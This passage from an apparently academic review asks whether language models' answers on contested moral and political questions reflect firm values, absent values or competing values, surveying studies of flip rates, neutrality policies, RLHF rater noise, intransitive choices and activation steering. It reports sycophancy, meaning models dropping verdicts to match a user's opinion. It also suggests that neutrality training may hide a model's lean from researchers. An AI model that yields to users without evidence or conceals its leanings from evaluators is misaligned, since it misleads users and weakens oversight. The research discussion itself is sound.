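Steady answers to a fixed prompt may reflect position lock, in which a model always chooses the option in the same position. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in one order throughout. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could classify the options, the answer that raised a model's score came second, so a model that always chose the second option would appear to hold strong secular and emancipative values. The researchers found that models kept roughly the same ranking across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even though their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A preference for the second option could also persist across all of those changes. A small pilot that tested both orders had found no substantial effect, but its details no longer exist.

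The extremity figures give a rough idea of how much flipping remains in a balanced test. On a dilemma with extremity e, a model chooses its favoured value with probability (1 + e)/2, so the formula 2p(1 − p) gives a flip rate of (1 − e²)/2. Across several dilemmas, the average flip rate can't exceed the result of applying this formula to the average extremity. For Opus 4.8, that maximum is 44% through the command-line program and 30% through the direct interface with reasoning. For Opus 5 in English, it is about 7%. These figures include any flips caused by reversing the options, so the rate for a fixed prompt could be lower or, if the model is locked, zero.

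The test could have caused much of the apparent indecision that Opus 4.8 showed on these 18 dilemmas, and Opus 5 showed little indecision. But the dilemmas are mostly mild ones about work and everyday life, so we can't infer from them how often either model would change its answer about euthanasia.

Longer texts vary more, even when a model isn't choosing between options. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write passages for, against and neutral about 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's own arguments for each side. About 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. This share was the same at temperature zero, so random sampling wasn't responsible, and the researchers attribute the variation to the wording of the prompts.

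However, the prompts differed in more than wording. One might ask for a news article on mitigating climate change, while another asked for a different kind of text about a different aspect of the subject. The scoring method was also unreliable for single passages. The 88% therefore includes reasonable responses to different requests as well as scoring errors, and only an unknown part reflects sensitivity to trivial changes.

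Even with a perfectly fixed prompt, models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and these corrections can't remove that kind of inconsistency.

### A faulty test or a weak preference?

Messing treats variation between reworded prompts as error only if all the versions measure the same thing. Versions that differ only in whether "God" is capitalised clearly do, but versions that use different political terms often don't. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded terms moved models' answers towards the side those terms suggest, and in some cases reversed the model's position. "Assisted suicide" and "assisted dying" refer to the same practice, but each term brings different considerations to mind and hints at what the person asking believes. A model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to those considerations or deferring to the user's apparent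 view, and neither is random error.

When the change really is trivial, a flip can show both that the test is faulty and that the preference is weak, because a firm preference would not have flipped under the same change, as in Huang's model of moral choices.

This suggests comparing issues. If a trivial change moves a model's answers on euthanasia but not on women's rights, its preference on euthanasia is probably weaker. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison across nine models and 24 political issues. The researchers asked each question directly and then in four other ways, including changing the language and adding an opposing argument. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. On two issues, including the 2017 blockade of Qatar, no model changed its stance.

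Mistral's model changed its answers most often, which the researchers took as a sign that it held its political stances weakly. That is plausible, but an opposing argument is a reason to reconsider, and a model that never responded to one would be stubborn. Changes caused by reordering the options would be better evidence of a weak stance.

The direction of the changes also suggests that a preference limited how far the wording could move the model's answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that, on five of six topics, a model moved towards the user's opinion mainly when that opinion matched its own general lean, and resisted opinions on the other side. A model with no lean should have followed users equally far in both directions. The limits of the scale can't explain the result, because a model that already leans one way has less room to move further that way.

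Averaging over many versions of a question can help separate the two explanations if the researcher also looks at the results for each version. If a model says yes to four equivalent wordings with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, it clearly leans towards yes, and the differences are measurement error. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the answer depends on the wording. A questionnaire that always used the same wording could make this second model's answers steadier, but they would then depend on which wording the researcher had picked. The model may have no value that bears on the question, or each wording may bring out a different one of its values.

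## Is there evidence that models have no value on some issues?

If a model's answer on euthanasia depends on the wording of the question, the model may have no value that bears on the issue. In that case, it should favor neither side on average when a tester varies the order of the options and other details of the format. Its answers should not correlate with its answers to related questions, such as whether doctors may withdraw life support at a patient's request. Its answers should also make no difference to its conduct, for example when it drafts a policy for a hospice. Finally, it should change sides easily under pressure, since it has no reason to resist.

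None of these signs is enough by itself. An even split could also come from two values of equal strength. A lean toward one side doesn't prove that there is a value behind it, either. People who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act supported it because of its name, and a single word in a question could sway a model in the same way. The evidence that a model has no value on an issue is strong only if several signs appear together on that issue, and researchers have mostly looked for them one at a time.

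### Models that declined to take sides

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that asks whether people agree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four possible answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier papers that gave this test to language models used prompts meant to make the models pick one of the four.

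Röttger and colleagues listed the four answers without telling the models to choose one. Four of the ten models never chose an answer, and another did so once. The model that chose most often, a small one from the French company Mistral, did so on only 76% of the propositions.

The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an answer. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, usually because it was an AI. Models argued for both sides in 63 replies, argued for only one side in 22, and refused to answer in 6. Since 95 replies included the disclaimer and 22 argued for only one side, at least 17 did both. A disclaimer is therefore poor evidence that nothing in the model favours one answer.

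When pressed to choose, two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no usable answers, even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied on more than 80% of the propositions. Whether a model picks a side evidently depends a good deal on how its developer trained it to follow instructions.

When the models were forced to answer, their answers were often unstable. The researchers put each proposition to GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral model in ten almost identical wordings. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. Each model stayed on one side for its remaining propositions. If each answer had been a coin toss, all ten would have matched on only one proposition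 in 512, on average.

But some answers that were steady across wordings changed with the format. When the models had to express an opinion in a blog post or on a podcast, for example, GPT-3.5's majority answer changed on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23. All 42 changes were from agreeing to disagreeing. Random answers would have changed in both directions, so one format or the other must have biased the models towards a particular answer. On about a third of the propositions, these two models had no preference strong enough to keep their answer the same when the format changed. They would behave this way if they had no relevant values, but also if their values were weak. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent.

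### "Equal" and "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 broad values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, two at a time. A model could choose one of the two values, or decline to choose by calling them equal or answering that it depends. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model.

The two neutral options are "equal", which suggests indifference, and "depends", which suggests that the weight of each value varies with the circumstances. Neither means "I have no view". Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends", which is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

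The forced choices are more informative. Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas whose possible actions served different values. They ranked the values by how often each one won, and compared this ranking with the one from the abstract questions. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time in both tasks, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer the abstract questions neutrally, and the researchers dropped those neutral answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing the model to choose where it would have answered neutrally had apparently added little but noise, while its remaining answers did predict its choices in the dilemmas.

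This is fairly good evidence that some forced answers don't reflect a lasting preference. It doesn't show that the values are missing, because a model that weighs truthfulness against privacy case by case would also give an uninformative answer when forced to rank them in the abstract. The higher correlation is also based on less data. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and even the least neutral model chose between the values in only about 62 of them, which is fewer than eight comparisons per value.

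When models could answer neutrally in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This may not mean that their values and conduct are unrelated, because the researchers again excluded the neutral answers, and for many models too few decisions remained to make a reliable ranking.

### Neutrality as company policy

A model may also decline to take sides because its developer trained it to. OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should generally present the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It should, however, clearly state that slavery and genocide are wrong if asked about them.

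One of the approved replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" begins "I don't have any opinions on that". When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. A model that learned to reply this way might give arbitrary answers in a forced-choice test, whatever its preferences.

The disclaimer also doesn't reliably show whether the model has an opinion. OpenAI lets developers change the default. If a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the approved reply to a question about whether it supports the policy is no, and "I don't have any opinions on that" becomes a violation. The instruction changes what the model should answer, but it is hard to see how it could change whether the model had an opinion beforehand.

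A policy like this might help explain why models are steady on women's rights and unsteady on euthanasia, since it tells them to be firm on fundamental rights and neutral on most other moral questions. However, the clearest example of that contrast was Llama 3, a Meta model, so OpenAI's policy can't be the direct cause.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar policy but gives a different reason for it. Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that match a list of character traits written in the first person. In one, Claude is generally happy to offer opinions but avoids taking sides on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration because "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". A person who says this usually has an opinion. Another trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. If this worked, it would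 also hide a lean from researchers.

Training of this kind might remove a lean or only conceal it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) offers limited evidence on which it does. It tested OpenAI's models for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as their own, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions but moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and expressing personal opinions was one of the most common forms. So their neutrality does not hold under all conditions. The models may just have been echoing the user, but strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones. Echoing alone should have produced equal bias in both directions, unless the liberal questions were more provocative.

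Neutrality could count as a value, at least in a model that reliably leaves people to form their own views on abortion, guns and immigration. That value helps decide whether the model should share a verdict on euthanasia, but not what the verdict should be.

### Giving way under pressure

If a model has no view, it should be easy to persuade. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to suit the user without new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) traced this behaviour through 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) from 30 open model lineages.

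Each trial begins with a short moral story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, and they test every story with both "wrong" and "acceptable" as that verdict. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

In most lineages, models already gave way to opposing opinions before post-training, the stage usually blamed for this. At the end of the first stage of pre-training, OLMo-3 7B, an open model, was 24 percentage points more likely to abandon the planted verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. The gap had grown to 59 points 2,000 training steps later, after instruction-style text entered the training data. Post-training increased the effect in some lineages and reduced it in others,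 with a median change of 11 points.

Planting the verdict makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can abandon a planted verdict without changing its own view. Suppose a model is certain that the peanut cookies were wrong and ignores the first answer the researchers wrote for it. It will keep every planted "wrong" and drop every planted "acceptable", so it will abandon half of the planted verdicts. A model that answers at random will also abandon half. At the end of that first stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of planted verdicts after a neutral remark, which is close to what either model would do.

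Huang and Cai also measure deference, which can distinguish these two cases from easy yielding. Deference is half the difference between a model's probability of answering "wrong" when the user says "wrong" and its probability of doing so when the user says "acceptable", averaged over both planted verdicts. A model that ignores the user scores 0, and one that always adopts the user's side scores 0.5. The finished base version of OLMo-3 7B scored 0.42.

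The models yielded very easily, but the stories were about common-sense morality, where most people agree. The same kinds of pressure also changed models' verdicts on factual claims. A model can have learned a fact and still drop it when a user objects, so yielding may only show that the user's opinion outweighs whatever the model has learned.

Absence alone also does not easily explain which stories models give way on. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant both come from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. On the peanut story, the user's opposing opinion raised the probability that Hermes-3 would abandon the planted verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised it only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. More generally, testing the base models gave almost no information about which stories their released versions would give way on, beyond what answers without pressure already showed. If models yielded where pre-training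 had left them with no view, those built on the same base should have yielded on more of the same stories. Most of the pattern formed during post-training, which may have strengthened different values in different models or just taught them to defer in different situations.

### Firm preferences about tasks

The best evidence that models don't generally lack preferences comes from choices that have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and made each model carry out whichever task it chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions of the kind people post on Quora, picked one and answered it. Each model made 900 choices, and the experiment used 200 questions in ten categories.

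The preferences were strong enough that a question from a model's favourite category would typically beat one from its least favourite about 97% of the time. The models also tended to agree with one another. They liked explaining concepts and answering questions written to prompt the kind of reflective essay that models produce when they can write about anything.

Wang and colleagues measured coherence by counting cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. More capable models tended to produce fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

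Some of that trend could come from position bias. The researchers randomized the order of the two options, so a model that always chose the first one would produce as many cycles as a model that chose at random. When they removed the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened only to −0.60. In a separate experiment with professional tasks, from fields such as real estate and finance, the correlation was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. The evidence for growing coherence is therefore reasonably good for the Quora questions but poor for the professional tasks.

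Developers don't seem to have trained some of these preferences deliberately. For example, models preferred shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones, although companies want models that will do tedious work. This weakens the argument that models have no value on an issue if no developer trained them to have one. A model could have picked up a view on euthanasia as a side effect of other training. The researchers had no base models to compare, so they can't tell at which stage of training the preferences arose.

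However, these experiments measured which question a model would choose to answer, not which side it would take in its answer. A person can reliably prefer gardening to filing tax returns and have no opinion on monetary policy. The features that make one task preferable to another, such as how well the question is written, are also mostly irrelevant to choosing a side on a contested issue, and ranking two tasks need not involve any conflict between principles.

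All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements. This could reflect neutrality training, having little to say, or a broader aversion to giving unwelcome answers. When an honest reply was likely to displease the person asking, the models' preference for a question fell by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At that difference, a model would choose the question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Almost any verdict on abortion will displease somebody, so a model with this aversion might avoid the subject even if it leans one way.

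### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Absent values could also come from the people who rate models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a developer collects such ratings, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the language model to score well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort the ratings into four categories:

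- Nonattitudes, as in opinion surveys, come from raters who have no preference.
- Constructed preferences are judgements that raters put together on the spot from whatever considerations stand out.
- Measurement artefacts come from a faulty task or a careless reading of it.
- Genuine preferences tend to be stable over time and across equivalent wordings. They also fit the rater's related attitudes and predict what the rater does.

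In one set of ratings, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as nonattitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers classified only the inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show that most ratings are nonattitudes. They also concern mainly trivial content. On value-laden material, most of the inconsistent ratings counted as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. This result depends partly on definition, since Ghafouri and colleagues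 call a rating a nonattitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. Still, the result suggests that on contested issues, models learn more from people whose reasons shift than from people who have no reasons.

A second dataset contained ratings of how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers think this suggests that much of RLHF treats noise as human values. But the inconsistent raters were more lenient as a group, and some may sincerely have thought the prompts harmless. Removing any group with a distinctive view would reverse some close majorities.

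Raters with nonattitudes, meaning no real preference, would tend to leave a model with a weak lean rather than none if they answer at random. Suppose half of all raters choose at random between replies A and B, and 70% of the rest prefer A. The share choosing A is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60%. A standard reward model sets the difference in reward between the replies to the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A, so the difference falls from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The reward still favours A, but about half as strongly.

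Training would leave a model with no lean only if almost every rater lacked an opinion or the real opinions cancelled out. Opinions could well cancel out on a contested issue. If half the raters favour A and half favour B, the difference in reward is ln(1) = 0, and training pushes the model in neither direction, even if every rater has a firm view. This is inference about what training would do, since Ghafouri and colleagues trained no models and leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings would improve one.

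### Issues that do not exist

There seems to be no published test of models' values that resembles the survey questions about fictitious laws, and the nearest equivalents concern facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses statements about cities that exist only in novels, films and games, and about diseases from a book of invented ailments. It also uses statements containing made-up names that should not appear in any model's training data. These statements have no real-world truth value, so a model has no fact to recall.

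*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) comes closer to asking for an opinion. In one step, an interviewing model invents a plausible expert, such as a Cambridge professor, attributes a view to her and asks the tested model to evaluate it, without hinting that she isn't real. But the test scores replies for factual accuracy, so it doesn't record whether a model takes sides in a dispute it can't know anything about.

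A version for values would need careful design. A model that values privacy could oppose an invented surveillance bill every time, and its answer would express a value even though the bill was new to it. To show how a model answers when it has no relevant value, the invented issue would have to engage none of its general values. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a model's forced answer on euthanasia is only a response to being told to choose.

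## Is there evidence that models hold competing values?

A model with no values relevant to euthanasia and a model with two conflicting values could have the same flip rate, but their answers should respond to different changes in the question. Suppose a model values both relieving suffering and protecting life. Emphasizing the patient's pain should make it more likely to answer yes, emphasizing pressure on disabled patients should make it more likely to answer no, and changing the patient's home town should have no effect. The same two values should also influence its answers about withdrawing life support. If Alvarez and Brehm's account of abortion attitudes also applies to models, giving the model more facts should not make its answers stable.

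Models' judgments of everyday quarrels offer some evidence of this pattern. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged each post before and after small edits. Irrelevant edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than chance variation would explain. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%.

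In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her very anxious. Three of the four models first answered that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him paternalistic, and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. The new sentence seems to have led the models to give more weight to respect for her choice than to concern for her health. But it may also have made him sound less likeable, and the models may have come up with their reasons after reaching the verdict.

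As with survey answers about the Monetary Control Act, following a cue in the wording is weak evidence of a value. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of choices that one weak preference plus random noise could not produce.

### Choices that no single ranking explains

Chawla and colleagues looked for such a pattern in seven open-weight models, using four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had right answers and asked which of two American cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, and the people differed in ways such as age, sex, profession and whether they were crossing legally.

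Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each, with random letters as labels.

The test relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The rule says that it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, whenever the first two probabilities are at least one half:

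p(A over C) ≥ the larger of p(A over B) and p(B over C)

A single noisy ranking always follows this rule. It gives each item a score, and random errors in the scores sometimes let the lower item win. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either, and errors reverse a large lead less often than a small one. In the standard logistic version, if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73%, and A beats C 88%. More noise moves all three figures closer to 50%, but the last never falls below the others.

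If the model in the first example chose A over C only 30% of the time, it would fall short of the rule by 0.5. Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all triples of items and compared the result with 1,000 sets of choices simulated from the best-fitting single ranking. The models usually fell short by more than the simulations did. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

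The researchers then repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess shortfall remained in every combination, for every model and every task, so differences in wording and order can't explain it. Its size varied widely. The typical excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The second figure is statistically significant but far too small to matter.

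The test also assumes that all items are equally noisy. Suppose a model has precise estimates of the sizes of cities A and B but only a rough estimate for C. It might choose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 58% of the time and A over C 66% of the time. This breaks the rule badly, even though the model has one ranking and only its estimate for C is imprecise. Uneven noise is a poorer explanation for a full cycle, such as the one with the athlete, because errors that are equally likely in both directions don't change which option usually wins.

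A cycle is also different from a flip, because a model could show the same cycle with the athlete, the executive and the old woman while answering each of the three questions the same way every time. This could happen if one pair made the model compare professions and another made it compare ages. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) allows for this by representing a model's priorities as a network of pairwise preferences that depends on the context, instead of a single list.

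### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several latent orderings, which are unobserved, internally consistent rankings, and that each choice follows one of them. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Its overall preferences are therefore circular, even though each ranking is consistent, and the flip rate on each pair is 0.44.

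They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest it arises because millions of people with incompatible values wrote the training text, and many raters with different standards judged the model's answers. This explanation does not settle whether all the rankings belong to one agent.

Their statistical model is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, a standard way of turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

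p(A over B) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θₖ(A) − θₖ(B))))]

The sum runs over the rankings, numbered k. The weight πₖ is the share of choices that use ranking k, θₖ(A) is A's score in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of those choices that the model makes by tossing a fair coin.

A mixture of rankings with fixed weights can't produce every cycle. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the probabilities of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. If a language model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, and no such mixture could explain them. The pair being compared would have to influence which ranking the model used.

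To summarize the weights, the researchers calculate an effective number of orderings:

effective number = exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

The value is 2 when a model uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 when it uses them 90% and 10% of the time. In the table of results, asterisks mark fits that failed the researchers' reliability checks.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
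| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human choices split into three rankings. The first, with 59% of the weight, puts children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, puts doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. These choices came from many people, so the rankings may belong to different people, none of whom is ambivalent. The figure of 2.57 therefore measures disagreement among people and isn't a benchmark for ambivalence in one respondent.

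The researchers also tested the mixture on choices it had not been fitted to, holding back a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, it predicted these choices at least as accurately as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

### Rankings that are not values

It is hard to read multiple rankings as competing values, because models also have them on factual questions. Qwen 2.5 14B appears to have between four and five rankings of isotopes by half-life, a subject on which competing values are implausible. OLMo 3 7B has about twice as many rankings of cities by population as of people in the road. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking on the moral dilemmas, where we would most expect values to compete.

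Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings in the moral task as different systems of value, but accept that factual rankings reflect "structured confusion". DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, puts Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, when the correct place is 19th. The statistics are the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on the subject of the questions, and a model could be confused about moral dilemmas too. Their interpretation would be more convincing if each ranking corresponded to a recognizable value. The two main human rankings do, but one of Gemma 3 12B's rankings favors sparing pregnant women and sacrificing children in strollers.

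The size of the violations also doesn't match the number of rankings. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess on the moral dilemmas was 0.033 for Gemma 4 31B, which has one ranking, and 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B, which has nearly four. Something other than a mixture of rankings must be causing at least some of the violations.

The highest counts are the least certain. When the researchers tested their method on simulated choices, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, the most it could find. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is almost at that limit. The method also had trouble when there were many rankings that largely agreed, and competing moral values often agree on most cases. The mixture used choices pooled across all four wordings, two of which gave the model a role to play, so a ranking could partly reflect the role.

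Chawla and colleagues speak only of "as if" rankings and note that nobody has independently confirmed the ones they inferred. They suggest that looking at a model's internal activity could be one way to confirm them.

### Looking inside the model

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts among ten values, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and privacy. In one request, a user wants to remove a wasp nest without professional help, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. The researchers recorded the internal activity of five small and medium-sized models and had another model judge which value each response favoured.

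They then gave each value a position on a shared scale, so that the distance between two values would help predict which one won. To check that the positions did more than summarise the results, they left out all judgements on one pair, such as honesty against privacy, and predicted its outcomes from the other pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the model.

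Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity along the predicted direction also shifted its responses towards the intended value on all eight pairs tested. The average difference between pushing one way and the other was 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3 points for random directions. This is better evidence than choices alone, because it shows that conflicts between different pairs of values involve some of the same internal mechanisms.

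However, the shared scale mostly separates helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy and harmlessness. It was much worse at predicting conflicts between two protective values, and adding a second dimension helped little. A single tendency ranging from compliance to caution could produce most of these results. Ambivalence requires two values that can both be strong at once, but a middle position on this range could mean either that both are strong or that neither matters. A conflict over euthanasia also may not resemble one over whether to help with a wasp nest.

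### Which values win under pressure?

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the circumstances of a conflict to see which value models' responses expressed more strongly. They chose 12 pairs of opposed values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which holds that some of the values naturally oppose each other. They wrote 36 scenarios, turned these into 1,440 questions and put them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed each value.

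In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction, Schwartz's term for independent thought and action. The models answered neutrally, then as someone on one side, such as a security official, and then as someone on the other, such as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 model-value pairs, the value scored highest when the model played someone who favored it, lower when it answered neutrally, and lowest when it played someone who opposed it. Ambivalent models would be expected to show this pattern, but a model with no values of its own could also produce it by playing the assigned role. When instructed to, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max put any of the ten values first, even power and hedonism, which they otherwise ranked near the bottom.

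The results under pressure are more informative because the prompt didn't assign a side. The models were told that delay would lead to systemic failure and that they had to choose immediately, without compromise. All ten gave security higher priority and hedonism lower priority than in ordinary conflicts. Achievement rose in nine, while tradition and stimulation fell in nine. On average, 8.1 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance.

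Pressure therefore changed the models' priorities systematically. But the threat of systemic failure is itself a reason to care about security, so the models may have been responding to that threat rather than to urgency. That would still fit the idea that answers follow whichever value is prominent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly describes the effects of the setting in which a model works as "structured, not stochastic". Across five models, the setting affected preferences more than rewording or random sampling did. Of 50 outcomes the models ranked, 60.8% changed places between at least one pair of settings, although moving one place may be enough to count.

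Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also asked the models to criticize each value. Every model gave negative evaluations of six values, including tradition and achievement. None did so for self-direction or universalism, and only half did for security and benevolence. A model that was just following instructions should have criticized all ten values about equally, so this difference is some evidence of real values, or at least of strong habits from training.

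Little of the study concerns ambivalence. A model can be ambivalent only between values it holds, and just one of the 12 pairs, self-direction against security, combines two of the four values that the models were less willing to criticize. In the other 11 pairs, the models readily criticized at least one of the two values. The study also reports average scores, so we can't tell from it how often a model changed its answer to the same question.

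### Does deliberation settle the answer?

If models change their answers because they answer too quickly, reasoning first should make the answers more stable. It might not do so for an ambivalent model, which could still see both sides. Zaller and Feldman found no sign that thinking first made people's answers more stable, and results for models are similar.

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions on 20 subjects, including abortion and immigration, putting each question to each model five times. The models answered directly, after reasoning, or after reasoning and then reviewing that reasoning. The researchers scored reliability from 0 to 1 according to how close together the five answers were. Reasoning lowered the score in nine of the ten models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.92 to 0.90 after reasoning and to 0.89 after the review, while Llama 3.2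 3B's fell from 0.92 to 0.82 after the review.

These changes are mostly small. At a score of 0.92, two answers differed on average by about a third of a step on a five-point scale, and at 0.89 by a little under half a step. Kour and colleagues suggest that reasoning may reveal conflicts, which would fit ambivalence, or may take a different direction each time. A longer reply involves many more random draws, so the second explanation would apply even to a model with no values.

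Madur tested newer models with their built-in reasoning switched off and on. Reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% to 9% of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model, and more often changed the moral theory cited in support, on 9% to 19%. A model that cites different moral theories for the same verdict may hold several values that agree on that case, or it may just be attaching labels to a verdict it would have given anyway.

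Reasoning seemed to bring the five models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so we would expect some increase on any second attempt, even without reasoning. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed. Even a real increase would show that different models had converged, not that any one model's answers had become more stable.

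Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked at what models wrote while reasoning about the Reddit quarrels. They gave four reasoning models 1,200 cases in three formats that differed in, for example, whether the explanation came before or after the verdict. Changing the format altered 19.4% of verdicts, not much less than the 22% to 28% they had found for models without extended reasoning. When a model rechecked its conclusion in all three formats, its verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked.

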